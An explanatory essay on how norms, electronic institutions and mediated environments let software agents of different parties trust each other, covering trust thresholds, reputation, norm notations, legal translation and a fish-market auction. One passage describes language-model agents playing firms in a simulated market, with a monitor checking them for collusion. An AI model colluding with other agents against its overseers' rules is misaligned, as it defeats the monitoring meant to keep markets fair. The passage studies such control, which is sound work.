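# Norms, Institutions and Mediated Environments as a Basis for Trust Between Agents of Different Parties

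## Why would an agent trust the setting and not the stranger it deals with?

A software agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation, its principal, and chooses its own steps towards the principal's goal. When agents of different principals trade, negotiate or divide up work, each depends on others that it cannot inspect and may never have met. Research on electronic institutions, which began in the late 1990s, proposes surrounding the agents with explicit rules and safeguards, so that an agent can rely on the setting even when it has no reason to trust its partner. The same problem arises again with language-model agents, which use a large language model to plan and choose their actions.

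The problem arises in open multi-agent systems, which agents can join or leave at will. d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, in *Communicating Open Systems*, describe the agents in such systems as heterogeneous, because different people develop them, in different languages and architectures, to represent different parties with their own goals. No agent can access another's internal state. A designer who built all the agents could program each of them to deal with the others in an orderly way. Noriega, in *Fencing the Open Fields*, observes that once unknown agents can take part, the system may need devices like those people use to regulate their own affairs, such as contracts, standard procedures, markets and laws.

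### A purchase from an unknown seller

Suppose a laboratory sends out a buying agent to find replacement filters. The agent finds a seller's agent it has never dealt with. The seller asks 80 euros for filters worth 100 to the laboratory and wants payment before shipping. The laboratory gains 20 euros if the right filters arrive and loses 80 if nothing arrives.

*Trust in Social Relations* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook) defines trust as the willingness to become vulnerable to another party whose actions one cannot control. The most developed theory of trust for software agents is in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000), which treats trust as the mental side of delegation. An agent with a goal hands part of its plan to another agent and accepts the risk that the other will fail.

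Whether the bet pays is a matter of simple arithmetic. Write G for the gain if the partner performs, L for the loss if it cheats, and p for the chance that it performs. The expected result of dealing is pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

p > L / (G + L).

With G = 20 and L = 80, the threshold is 80/100, or 0.8, so the buying agent should pay only if it estimates that the seller is more than 80% likely to perform.

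The formula assumes that the alternative is to do nothing and that the laboratory cares only about average outcomes. Castelfranchi and Falcone drop both assumptions. An agent usually has other partners to choose from. If a familiar supplier offers a sure gain of 5, the expected gain from dealing with the stranger has to exceed 5 instead of zero, and the threshold rises to 0.85. They also set a limit on acceptable damage, and the agent should refuse any deal that could exceed it, however small the probability.

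It is harder to say where p comes from. The economist Oliver Williamson held that the word "trust" adds nothing to the description of a calculated risk, at least in commerce. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree if trust is only a number, but they object that the number results from beliefs about the partner and the circumstances, and that nobody can work out how to change it without knowing which belief is weak. In their model, the degree of trust is the product of how firmly the agent believes three things: that circumstances give the partner the opportunity to do the task, that the partner is able to do it, and that it will do it. For a partner with a mind, the last term is itself the product of the belief that the partner intends to act and the belief that it will persist. The model assumes that all these beliefs are independent.

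The terms can be read as probabilities. If the agent buying the filters assigns a probability of 0.9 to the circumstances (the payment reaches the right account and the parcel gets through), 0.95 to the seller's ability to deliver and 0.9 to its will to do so, the product is 0.77, just below the threshold. A tracked delivery service that raises the first term to 0.99 brings the product to 0.85, making the purchase worthwhile although nothing about the seller has changed.

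Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust in the partner's own powers and motives internal trust, and trust in the surroundings external trust. An agent needs less trust in its contractor when the environment is safe and reliable, and it can accept a less safe environment when it trusts the contractor strongly. Repairing weak internal trust means working on the partner's competence or motives, while repairing weak external trust means setting up guarantees, rules and infrastructure. Castelfranchi and Falcone regard reliance on contracts and surveillance as a facet of trust rather than a replacement for it, because an agent that relies on a safeguard is trusting that safeguard.

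### Why experience and reputation run out

The most familiar basis for trust is direct experience. Schilke and colleagues describe partners who begin with small exchanges, see whether the other side honours them, and move on to larger ones. The prospect of further business also supports trust, because a partner that expects many profitable deals has something to lose by cheating in this one. Neither helps the laboratory, which has never dealt with the seller and, if it needs filters only once in five years, can expect almost no further business with it.

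*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) gives the standard model of this predicament. Two traders can each be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, while the partner loses β. In a single exchange, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and earn 0. If the same two traders meet repeatedly and care enough about later rounds, they can sustain honesty, because each can respond to cheating by cheating in the next round.

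They also show that the same two people need not meet again, provided that everybody knows what everybody else has done. If a trader cheats one partner, the next one punishes him. Let δ stand for the weight a trader gives to the next deal relative to this one. Honest trade is stable in their model if δ is at least as large as both β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β). With α = 2 and β = 1, both equal one half, so traders must value the next deal at least half as much as the present one. Reputation, the second ground for trust, therefore depends far less on any single relationship than direct experience does.

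A boycott works only if traders know who has cheated, and in a large community it would cost too much to keep every trader informed about every other. Milgrom and colleagues argue that the private judges of medieval commercial law solved this problem. A judge heard disputes and answered queries about a trader's past, and only a trader who had made such a query could bring a dispute. The judges could do little to force a merchant from a distant town to pay, but they passed on enough information for others to boycott him. Edwards and Ogilvie challenge this history in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, finding that public institutions, not private arrangements, enforced contracts at the fairs that inspired the model. The model survives as theory, and on both accounts word of mouth alone was not enough.

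Reputation also requires agents to keep the same name. Friedman and Resnick (1999) noted in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that people on the internet can easily change theirs, and a program can register a new account at least as easily as a person can. Their model has a large population in which some players leave each period and newcomers replace them. Players meet in random pairs for a single exchange with the payoffs just used (1 each if both are honest, 2 for cheating an honest partner, who loses 1), and each sees the full record attached to the other's current name.

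When players can't change their names, a mild rule keeps everyone honest: players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and punish the rest. This works as long as no more than half the players leave each period. The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, get a payoff of 2 instead of the 1 that honesty would have earned, and return under a new name to be treated as a newcomer. A harsher rule, under which one act of cheating makes everyone cheat forever, restores honesty in theory, but a single accidental mistake ends all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that with a small, steady rate of mistakes or of malicious players, no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players.

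When agents can easily take new names, newcomers are distrusted, and no better punishment rule can prevent this. A buying agent that finds an empty record cannot tell an honest beginner from a cheat on its tenth account, so it distrusts the honest beginner too.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to deter participants from escaping a bad reputation by taking a new name. An entry fee makes a new name expensive, but it also keeps out participants who stand to gain little. An issuer can instead give each participant a single, unreplaceable identifier for each field of activity, so that a record of cheating stays with the participant without revealing who they are. Both make reputation among strangers depend on an institution that collects the fee or ensures that nobody gets a second identifier in the same field.

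### Relying on the place

The third ground for trust is the setting. Sociologists owe the idea largely to Lynne Zucker. *What is Trust?* (McKnight and Chervany, 2000) summarises her 1986 work, which traced how regulations and institutions in America enabled people to rely on strangers. Licensing, auditing, laws and enforcement bodies deterred the other party from doing harm, or punished it afterwards. A later paper that Zucker co-wrote, *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), distinguishes this institution-based trust from trust based on process and trust based on characteristics. Characteristics are of little use to the buying agent, because it can observe almost nothing of the seller's agent except what that agent chooses to send.

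McKnight and Chervany divide institution-based trust into structural assurance and situational normality. Structural assurance is the belief that a deal will probably succeed because guarantees, contracts, regulations, legal recourse or procedures are in place. In their example, a shopper who believes that encryption and the law protect against card fraud is readier to buy from a particular vendor. Situational normality is the belief that success is likely because the situation looks normal, with the usual roles and the steps in the proper order. In the filter purchase, a refund scheme would provide structural assurance. A fixed sequence of offer, acceptance, payment and dispatch would provide situational normality, which the seller would disrupt by suddenly asking for payment to a private account.

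McKnight and Chervany treat institution-based trust as an individual's belief about impersonal things, though they expect some sociologists to cringe at this. Their approach is convenient for software because a buying agent can keep separate estimates for the marketplace and the seller, and the marketplace may have a long record even when the seller has none. If 940 of the last 1,000 purchases from first-time sellers went well under the marketplace's rules, 0.94 is a reasonable starting value of p for the next first-time seller. The agent still needs trust, but now it places that trust in the marketplace. As Möllering (2005) points out, institutions themselves become objects of trust once people rely on them.

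In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, North calls institutions "the rules of the game in a society", the constraints people devise to shape their dealings with one another. His Nobel lecture includes formal constraints such as laws, informal ones such as conventions, and the enforcement of both. UNU-WIDER's *The Contribution of the New Institutional Economics* defines organisations, by contrast, as groups of individuals bound by a common objective. The company that runs a marketplace is therefore an organisation, while the marketplace's rules and the means of enforcing them are the institution. Noriega admits that people in the field often blur the two and also use "institution" for the body that backs the conventions.

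In a computer system, the rules of the game take the form of norms, which are explicit rules about what agents in a given role must, may or must not do, and under which conditions. For example, a seller must ship within five days of payment. A constitutive norm defines what something counts as. For example, an "accept" message that arrives before the offer expires counts as a binding purchase. Without such norms, the agents would only be exchanging text. Noriega compares this to a trial, which would be only a series of statements without a rule that ties the verdict to the prisoner's fate.

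An electronic institution is a set of such norms built into software that applies and enforces them, and through which the agents interact. Because every message passes through this software, the institution is also a mediated environment that can check, block, record or complete what the agents do. Noriega compares an institution to "a nicely fenced plot in an open field" and lists its functions as setting conventions that participants can invoke, keeping those conventions stable, enforcing commitments, allocating risk and blame, and controlling who enters and under what identity.

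Mexico's federal government requires its ministries, agencies and publicly owned companies to buy through a single online system, Compranet. An agency posts a call for bids, suppliers that have paid for the documents can ask for clarification, and every participant sees the questions and answers. The system keeps bids secret until the award, enforces the deadlines and stores copies of each document for appeals and audits. A small foreign supplier that knows nobody in the purchasing office can rely on that procedure when it bids.

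### How safeguards move the threshold

A safeguard can act on the loss, on the chance of performance, or on both. The loss is easier to see. Suppose the marketplace refunds 60 of the 80 euros when a seller cheats. L falls to 20, and the threshold falls to 20/40, or 0.5. A seller with an even chance of delivering, whom the buying agent ought to have refused, is now on the borderline. Other arrangements give other thresholds:

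| Arrangement for the 80-euro purchase | G | L | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Refund of 60 if the seller cheats | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| The same refund, for a fee of 4 on every purchase | 16 | 24 | 0.60 |
| Marketplace holds the payment until the filters pass inspection; a failed deal costs 5 in wasted time | 20 | 5 | 0.20 |

To raise p, the institution has to change what the seller does or which sellers take part. Suppose the filters cost the seller 60 euros to supply, so that it earns 20 from an honest sale and 80 from a fraudulent one. The marketplace now requires a deposit of 100, which the seller forfeits if the marketplace establishes that it cheated, as it does in three cases out of four. Fraud then costs the seller 75 on average and leaves it with 5, less than the 20 it would earn honestly, so a seller that compares the two will deliver. If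 the marketplace also repays the buyer's 80 euros out of the forfeited deposit, the buyer's average loss from fraud drops to 20, so the deposit lowers L as well as raising p. But the deposit affects only the seller's intentions. It does little about a seller that means well but cannot tell one filter from another, and checking sellers' competence before admitting them would do more in that case.

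The distinction matters because p can change when the institution changes L. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, studied Eachnet, an early Chinese counterpart of eBay. In October 2001 the site began to compensate cheated buyers for up to 3,000 yuan per transaction, which covered 98% of completed deals in full. Eleven months later it lowered the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100 yuan of any loss. Because the cut affected some price ranges more than others, the researchers could separate the effect of protection from that of the site's rapid growth. They could not do this well for the introduction of the scheme.

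Where protection was more generous, sellers received less favourable feedback and more official warnings, fewer listings ended in a sale, and the market was smaller. Cai and colleagues explain this with a model in which protected buyers are willing to pay more, prices rise, and the higher prices attract proportionally more dishonest sellers than honest ones. In the filter example, a buying agent facing p = 0.85 without protection expects to gain 5 euros. The 60-euro refund would raise that to 14 euros if sellers stayed as they were. If the refund attracted enough cheats to lower p to 0.45, the agent would expect to lose 2 euros and would be worse off than without protection.

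*Reputation and Regulations* found the opposite result on eBay itself. Buyer protection raised the quality of sellers, drove out more of the poor ones and increased total welfare by an estimated 2.9%. It also shrank the premium that sellers earned from a reputation badge, as one would expect if buyers relied on the guarantee instead of the seller's record. We can therefore infer little about p from a guarantee alone. Cai and colleagues conclude that measures to make buyers more trusting may fail unless sellers also get a reason to be more trustworthy.

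### The proposal

*From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour*, a position paper by Vázquez-Salceda from the mid-2000s, argues for building such settings deliberately. It describes an electronic institution as "a safe environment mediating in the interaction of agents". An explicit specification of norms describes the behaviour expected in that environment, and it should be expressive enough for the domain, readable by the agents and easy to maintain.

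The wish for explicit norms comes from the difficulty of updating a system when the rules change. Designers usually treat laws and house rules as requirements to consider at the start of a project, and the rules then become implicit in a series of design decisions. When a regulation changes, someone has to recheck every decision and all the code. If the norms are written separately in a language that agents can interpret, the designer can trace a changed rule to the procedures that depend on it. An agent can also trace a procedure back to the norm behind it, and use that norm to decide what to do when something happens that the procedure does not cover.

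Vázquez-Salceda assumes that agents will sometimes break norms to keep their autonomy, and accepts the argument that this can even benefit the system as a whole. The environment should therefore have a plan for every violation that includes a sanction, which is a consequence for the violator, and a repair, which returns the system to an acceptable state. If the seller fails to ship, suspending it is a sanction and refunding the laboratory is a repair. The suspension gives the next seller a reason to deliver, which raises p, and the refund lowers L.

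This approach assumes that the institution can neither observe nor control the internal state of agents from outside, so it treats them as black boxes. It cannot prevent an agent from having a forbidden action as a goal, or make it intend an obligatory one. This is in tension with Castelfranchi and Falcone's view that trusting another agent means having a theory of its mind, with beliefs about what it intends and how firmly. Under the black-box assumption, such beliefs can rest only on the agent's outward behaviour and the incentives that the setting creates. The benefit is that the institution can admit agents of any design, because it places no requirements on how they work internally.

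The assumption also determines how far the institution can go in preventing harm. Vázquez-Salceda argues that prevention requires full control over the agent that a norm addresses, and that without it the institution has to detect violations and react to them. The marketplace can refuse a late bid because bids pass through its own software, but it cannot stop the seller from shipping the wrong filters. It learns of this only when someone opens the parcel and reports it.

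## How are norms written so that every party's agent can apply them?

An institution can respond to a breach only if it has stated the rule beforehand, and the rule reassures strangers only if their agents can read it. If a marketplace's rules existed only in its own code, a seller's agent would learn of a bidding deadline only when its late bid failed, and a buyer's agent could not check how the rules protect buyers.

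ISLANDER, an early language for specifying electronic institutions, expresses most rules as a diagram. As Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum explain in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, the diagram shows which messages each role may send at each stage, and the system rejects any other message. The designer can also attach duties to certain messages, such as a duty to pay after winning an auction. But the language cannot express prohibitions, permissions, sanctions or time limits, so a designer cannot use it to require payment within two days.

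Explicit norms also suit a wider range of agents. Vázquez-Salceda, in *The Use of Norms and Electronic Institutions in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes agents whose designers built the norms into their code or protocols from agents that reason about norms themselves. A simple agent picks one of the institution's procedures and follows it. An agent that reasons about norms can also work out the consequences of breaking one. An institution that publishes its procedures and its norms can admit both kinds of agent.

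### The payment rule in two notations

Suppose the laboratory's agent bids for a used centrifuge at an online auction, where a winning buyer must pay within 48 hours. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose a small language for such rules. Each norm opens with OBLIGED, PERMITTED or FORBIDDEN and names the role it addresses. Next comes either a state of affairs or, after the word DO, an action. IF introduces a condition, and BEFORE or AFTER introduces a time. One of their examples forbids sellers to bid. Another forbids a buyer to have a negative balance, and a third obliges the allocator of a donated heart to assign it to a recipient within six hours of its removal. The payment rule looks like the heart rule with a condition added:

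```
OBLIGED((buyer DO pay(item, price))
        BEFORE (time(done(sell(item, buyer, price))) + 48hours)
        IF (done(sell(item, buyer, price))))
```

Here sell(item, buyer, price) stands for the auctioneer's act of selling the item to that buyer at that price, and done(...) becomes true once the act is complete. The duty to pay begins with the sale, and the time limit runs from the same moment. Because the same buyer, item and price appear in both the sale and the payment, the rule binds only the winner, who owes exactly the winning price.

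These three lines state the duty but not the consequences of ignoring it. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues therefore attach a formula for the violation, a way of detecting it, a sanction and a repair. In many theoretical logics, an agent has to fulfil an obligation the instant it arises, but a real program needs time to notice and react, so the violation begins only when the 48 hours have run out without payment. The auction house might then keep the buyer's deposit as a sanction and offer the centrifuge to the next-highest bidder as a repair.

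Political science arrived at a similar list of parts by studying how people govern themselves. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), proposed a syntax known as ADICO, after its five components: attributes, deontic, aim, conditions and "or else". ("Deontic" means concerned with duty and permission.) Later users added an object, which makes it ABDICO. The payment rule fits it like this:

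| Component | What it contains | The payment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | The people or agents addressed | A winning buyer |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not | must |
| Aim | The action or outcome | pay |
| Object | The thing acted on | the winning price |
| Conditions | When, where and how | within 48 hours of the sale, |
| Or else | The consequence of a breach | or else lose the deposit. |

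Crawford and Ostrom sort institutional statements into rules, norms and shared strategies, depending on which components are present. The full sentence in the table is a rule. Without the threat to the deposit it is a norm, and without "must" as well ("winning buyers pay within 48 hours") it is a shared strategy, a description of what people do. Computer scientists use "norm" with or without a sanction. Crawford and Ostrom's distinction would help an agent assess a marketplace, because a long list of duties with no "or else" offers it much less protection.

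*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the six-part version to govern language-model agents that play competing firms in a simulated market. One rule requires every firm to choose its production quantities independently. Each rule has a fixed identifier, and its "or else" is a change of status that the enforcement software can carry out. For the production rule, the change is from "active" to "warning". People can therefore read the same record that the software acts on.

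The condition in that rule is that a monitoring program has found evidence of collusion. This triggers enforcement, since firms presumably have to make their decisions independently even if no one has found evidence against them. In the payment rule, the condition specifies when the duty applies. So even designers who agree on a grammar can use its parts differently, and an agent that reads the condition the same way in both rules would misunderstand one of them.

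### Why only the auctioneer's "sold" makes a sale

The payment rule applies once a sale has been made, but any agent in the auction can send the word "sold". A constitutive norm therefore has to specify which agent's "sold" message counts as a sale. The philosopher John Searle gave such norms the form "X counts as Y in context C". Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, give the example of a bidder who raises a hand. The gesture is a bid only because the auction's rules make it one, and only once the auction has begun.

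In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned this idea into a formal logic of what they called institutionalised power. In the notation that Governatori and Rotolo use to explain it, EᵢA means that agent i brings it about that A, and the arrow ⇒ₛ means "counts as, in institution s". Agent i has the power to produce B by doing A when

EᵢA ⇒ₛ EᵢB.

Let A mean that the message "sold" has been sent, and B that the centrifuge is sold to the highest bidder. The formula holds when i is the auctioneer and fails for everyone else. The other agents have the practical ability to send the message, but they lack the power to sell the centrifuge by sending it.

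Counts-as rules have exceptions. Governatori and Rotolo suggest that someone who raises one hand while scratching their head has not made a bid. They therefore use a defeasible logic, in which a conclusion stands until contrary evidence or a stronger rule defeats it. One institutional act can also count as another. For example, a contract that one person makes in another's name has the same effect as if the other person had made it. Trade between software agents depends on this, because the laboratory, not its program, has to owe the money.

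Fornara, Viganò and colleagues, in *Artificial Institutions*, split "counts as" into two parts that a designer can change separately. Their model is called OCeAN, for ontology, commitments, authorisations and norms. A convention ties a type of message to an institutional action, and an authorisation ties the action to a role, under stated conditions. In OCeAN's notation, with the condition abbreviated, the power to sell could look like this:

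```
ExchMsg(declare, sender, participants, sell(item, buyer, price))
        =conv sell(item, buyer, price)

Auth(auctioneer, sell(item, buyer, price), highest_bid(item, buyer, price))
```

Under the convention, an agent sells an item by sending a declaration to all participants. The authorisation allows only the auctioneer to do this, and only in favour of the highest bidder. The action can also have preconditions, such as the item being unsold. If any of these requirements fails, the message changes nothing. Keeping the convention separate from the authorisation is convenient when an institution changes. In an example from Fornara and colleagues, a raised hand can still count as a "yes" vote when the list of people entitled to vote changes.

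Lacking authorisation is different from being under a prohibition. If a bidder's agent announces "sold", no sale takes place and nobody owes anything. If the auction house forbids auctioneers to sell to their own relatives and one does so anyway, the sale stands and the buyer owes the price, because the auctioneer had the power to sell, but the auctioneer has broken a norm. Fornara and colleagues compare this to a car owner who sells the car in breach of a commitment to a spouse.

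A designer can therefore make any unwanted institutional act either void or prohibited. If the act is void, the institution does not recognize it. A prohibited act still takes effect, which is better for outsiders because a buyer who didn't know the sale was prohibited keeps the centrifuge.

### From a rule for a role to one agent's debt

A designer writes norms before knowing which agents will join, so the norms have to address roles. But it is always a particular agent that fails to pay, at a particular time. OCeAN connects the two through commitments. When a specified event occurs and the conditions hold, a norm creates a commitment for each agent in the role. Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, provide a template for such norms. Leaving out its two fields for sanctions, the payment rule would read:

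```
debtors     = winner
creditor    = seller
start event = sell(item, buyer, price)
conditions  = true
content     = TP(pay(item, price), [start, start + 48h], ∃, ⊥)
```

TP stands for "temporal proposition", a statement tied to a period of time. The symbol ∃ means that the payment must happen at some moment in that period, and ⊥ means that the statement is not yet true or false. For a prohibition, the designer writes that the action does not happen and replaces ∃ with ∀, so that the statement must hold throughout the period.

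The sale creates a commitment in the state "pending". It becomes "fulfilled" if the payment arrives in time and "violated" if the period ends without payment. If the laboratory wins three auctions in a week, the same norm produces three commitments, each with its own deadline.

The debtor role in the template has to be "winner", a role that an agent acquires through the sale. The system creates a commitment for every agent in the debtor role, so if the template said "buyer" instead, every bidder would owe the price. Only the creditor can cancel the commitment, so the seller can forgive the debt if the template names the seller as creditor, but not if it names the auction house.

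This approach is attractive mainly because promises and norms take the same form. In Fornara and Colombetti's model, agents can't create norms while the system is running, but they can create commitments by sending messages. A seller's promise to ship by Thursday is a commitment, as is the buyer's debt, so an agent that can reason about one can reason about the other. The OBLIGED language covers only norms, so a designer who uses it needs a separate account of what a promise means.

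OCeAN does not guarantee that a set of norms is coherent. Fornara and colleagues left it for later work to detect norms that oblige an agent to do something it has no authority to do, or that give it conflicting commitments.

### From law to procedure

An auction house writes its own rules, so it can choose terms that software can check. Legislators often choose abstract terms so that one text covers many cases and lasts a long time. Vázquez-Salceda gives the example of a ban on discriminating by age when choosing who receives a donated organ. In deontic logic, the ban is one short formula, F(discriminate(x, y, age)), where F means "forbidden". But software can't enforce it by blocking an action, because an agent is very unlikely to have an action called "discriminate". The agent ranks candidates and assigns organs, and it can discriminate in how it does either.

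Vázquez-Salceda's HARMONIA framework bridges this gap in several steps. The worked example in Vázquez-Salceda's slides concerns ONT, the Spanish national transplant organisation, which has a duty to distribute organs appropriately:

| Level | The duty at this level |
|---|---|
| Abstract norm | ONT must ensure that the distribution of organs is appropriate. |
| Concrete norm | The allocation system must ensure that an organ is appropriate for a recipient before assigning it. |
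| Rule | Whenever the system has assigned an organ, it has already made sure that the organ is appropriate. |
| Procedure | Check the organ's quality, check its compatibility with the recipient, then assign it. |

The concrete norm uses only terms that the organisation has defined. At the rule level, the norm becomes a statement without the word "must" about the order of events, which a program can test. In a similar example to the payment rule, also from the slides, the duty to pay for goods before leaving becomes a rule that a buyer who leaves without paying commits a violation and incurs a fine.

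The first step relies largely on constitutive norms. Spanish law requires a living donor to consent but deliberately leaves "consent" undefined, so that new forms such as electronically signed documents can qualify without a change in the law. In HARMONIA, the organisation lists what counts as consent, such as signing a contract, carrying a will or telling one's family. Another organisation could adopt a different list under the same law, but within one organisation the list keeps two agents in the same role from each interpreting the term for themselves.

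The ban on age discrimination is harder to translate, because nobody can list all the acts that count as discriminating. A designer might forbid the ranking procedure to read a candidate's date of birth, or require the ranking to stay the same when two candidates swap ages and nothing else changes. Software can check either rule, but a ranking that favoured people in employment would pass both tests and still push most pensioners down the list. Translating the ban is a legal judgement, and someone with the authority to make it must do so before any agent can apply the resulting rule.

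Exceptions also make norms hard to translate into code. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues discuss Dutch rules on police registers of serious crime. Article 13.1 requires the system to record every automated retrieval of data unless a ministerial decree exempts it. Article 13.5 removes this duty when the retrieval results from linking registers and a report of the link exists. If a programmer translates each article separately, the two rules contradict each other about a reported link. Adding the exception to the conditions of the first rule removes the contradiction, but the resulting rule no longer corresponds to either article. If the legislature later adds an exception to the exception, nobody can easily tell which part of the rule to change.

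Their alternative, which was still work in progress, keeps one norm per article and marks 13.5 as an exception to 13.1. A program generates the combined rule after every change in the law. They chose to resolve conflicts in advance because they knew of no efficient implementation of defeasible logic. Governatori and Rotolo describe the version of defeasible logic they use as simple and efficient, so agents may be able to handle some exceptions as they arise.

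### When agents read the rules in ordinary language

A language-model agent can read an auction's conditions of sale as a lawyer wrote them, so norms can include vague terms. The agent can judge whether a donor's letter expresses consent, or whether a seller's packing was "reasonable", without a designer having listed the cases in advance. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, the rule requires firms to decide "independently", a word that an older agent could not have applied without a definition. However, the institution imposes penalties based on patterns that its monitoring program detects in public market data, so it does not rely on the firms' understanding of the word.

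However, each agent again has to work out for itself what the words mean, which HARMONIA's shared definitions were supposed to prevent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the result semantic divergence, where agents of different organisations use the same words with different meanings. They warn that even a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" in a structured message can mean different things to the two sides. The mismatch goes unnoticed because each agent acts consistently on its own reading, and an attacker could exploit it.

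Suppose the laboratory wins the centrifuge at 17:00 on a Friday. Its agent takes "48 hours" to mean two working days and sends the payment on Monday morning. The seller's agent counts clock hours, finds no money on Sunday at 17:00, claims the deposit and sells the machine to someone else. The word "authorised" is also ambiguous. The laboratory's agent may report that a payment is authorised once it falls within a spending limit, while the seller's agent takes this to mean that a manager has approved it and ships the goods.

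Even if both sides used the same model, their agents could understand a rule differently, because each agent also reads its own organisation's instructions and policies, which may use the words differently. Reid and colleagues also note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt, so a single agent may not interpret a rule the same way twice. Their report analyses risks and does not measure how often such misunderstandings occur between organisations.

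They recommend that the participating organisations agree on a shared vocabulary for terms with practical consequences, such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". The shared infrastructure can then enforce a message schema, a fixed format that lists the fields each type of message must contain. For the centrifuge, the schema could replace "48 hours" with a field for an exact date, time and time zone. The vocabulary could add a constitutive norm that a payment counts as made when the full price reaches the auction house's account.

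A schema controls the form of a message better than its meaning. The date field removes the confusion about working days, but without the definition of payment, the agents could still disagree about whether the buyer has to send the money by that date or the seller has to receive it. Reid and colleagues accept that agents can still interpret a schema's fields differently, and they propose that organisations also test their agents together in a shared environment, where such differences can be found before they cost anyone money.

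But the parties have to negotiate every precise definition, and each one gives up some of the flexibility that made "consent" useful to the Spanish legislature. It makes sense to define precisely the terms that trigger payments, penalties or transfers of ownership, and to leave the rest in ordinary language.

Definitions work best when they end in an event that the institution itself records, such as money arriving in its account. No such record can settle whether a used centrifuge is "in good working order", so for terms like this Reid and colleagues recommend a dispute-resolution clause that sets out how to reach an authoritative interpretation. Without one, the laboratory and the seller can each insist that their own agent acted correctly.

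## How does a mediated environment make dealings safer?

An agent can understand a rule and still break it. A mediated environment can prevent some breaches because its software checks each message against the rules before the message takes effect. The fullest description of such an environment is the formal model by d'Inverno and colleagues, who illustrate it with a fish market.

Their example copies a real kind of auction house, such as the one in Blanes, a port in Catalonia, described in Noriega's *Regulating Virtual Interactions* (2007). Fishermen bring their catch to the house, which labels each box with the weight, variety and quality of the fish. An auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer says "mine". Buyers must pay the house before they take the fish, and the house keeps a commission and pays the fishermen. A fisherman never has to find out whether a buyer can pay, because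 the house checks each buyer's credit before letting them bid.

### Roles, scenes and the institutional state

The electronic version starts from roles, such as buyer, seller, auctioneer and accountant. A role can have attributes that the institution may read and change, such as each buyer's credit. The designer can also forbid combinations of roles. In the fish market, nobody can be both auctioneer and buyer in the same auction, so the agent that calls the prices cannot sell to itself.

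Agents meet in scenes. A scene is a group activity with a fixed protocol, such as registering buyers or auctioning a box. d’Inverno and colleagues represent the protocol as a graph of the kind that ISLANDER uses, in which each link is a message or a silence that moves the conversation to its next stage. Their auction of a single box, which leaves out simultaneous bids for simplicity, works like this:

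| Stage | What can happen | Condition | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The auctioneer offers the box at a starting price | None | Bidding |
| Bidding | A buyer bids the current price | The buyer's credit covers it | Declaring the winner |
| Bidding | A buyer bids the current price | The buyer's credit is too low | Bidding |
| Bidding | Nobody bids for 200 milliseconds | None | Calling a price, one step lower |
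| Calling a price | The auctioneer calls the new price | It is above the reserve price | Bidding |
| Calling a price | The auctioneer withdraws the box | The price is no longer above the reserve | End |
| Declaring the winner | The auctioneer declares the sale, and the software charges the buyer | None | End |

Transitions connect the scenes into a network. They are waiting areas where agents choose their next scene and can change roles. The designer can attach conditions to the paths in and out. Some transitions offer a choice, while others hold agents until a whole group has arrived. For example, when the supervisor closes the fish market, the auctioneer, the accountant and two administrators can only leave together.

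The institutional state is the environment's running record of the scenes in progress, the agents in each scene and their roles, the messages so far, and the current values of attributes such as credit. It records commitments only indirectly. When a buyer wins a box in this model, the price it owes appears as a deduction from its credit and an entry in its list of purchases. d'Inverno and colleagues leave explicit operations for creating and discharging commitments to later extensions. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) had already described software that keeps a list of pending obligations, each naming an agent, a message it must send, and the scene in which it must send it.

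### How a governor handles a message

AMELI can run any institution specified in ISLANDER. It gives each agent its own governor, a component that carries all messages between that agent and the institution. Agents of different parties never exchange messages directly. Other components, which outside agents cannot access, manage the scenes, the transitions and the institution as a whole.

Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues explain in *Modeling Agent Institutions* that a governor holds the institution's specification and an up-to-date copy of its state. The governor admits a message only if it complies with the rules as they apply at that moment. It also informs its agent of events the agent is entitled to know about, so a buyer does not have to rely on a competitor's account of the current price.

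Suppose the auctioneer has called 10 euros for a box of cod and a buyer's agent sends a bid. The software first collects the message templates that the current stage allows. It fills in the box, the price and the auctioneer's name, which the conversation has already fixed, and leaves the bidder's name open. Then it compares the bid with these templates. A bid of 8 euros matches none of them and produces an error. A bid of 10 euros matches, so the software checks that the bidder's credit is at least 10 euros. If it is, the bid enters the record and the conversation moves on; otherwise, the software discards the bid and the auction stays at the same stage.

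### One buyer at the fish market

A restaurant sends a buying agent to the fish market with 300 euros to spend. The agent enters as a guest and cannot bid until it has asked for the role of buyer and the institution has checked its credentials. It also opens a line of credit with the institution. d'Inverno and colleagues let the designer decide how thorough the admission check should be. If the institution requires a deposit or a bank guarantee, it keeps out agents that cannot pay, so fishermen don't risk selling to them.

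The first box contains 12 kilos of hake. The starting price is 150 euros, the reserve price is 90, and each silence lowers the price by 5. After six silences, or a little over a second, the price reaches 120 and the agent bids. Its message must name this box and this price. If the agent had tried to claim the box for 100 euros while the price was still 120, the software would have refused. This protects the fisherman's income and also rival buyers, who might have bid at 115 or 110.

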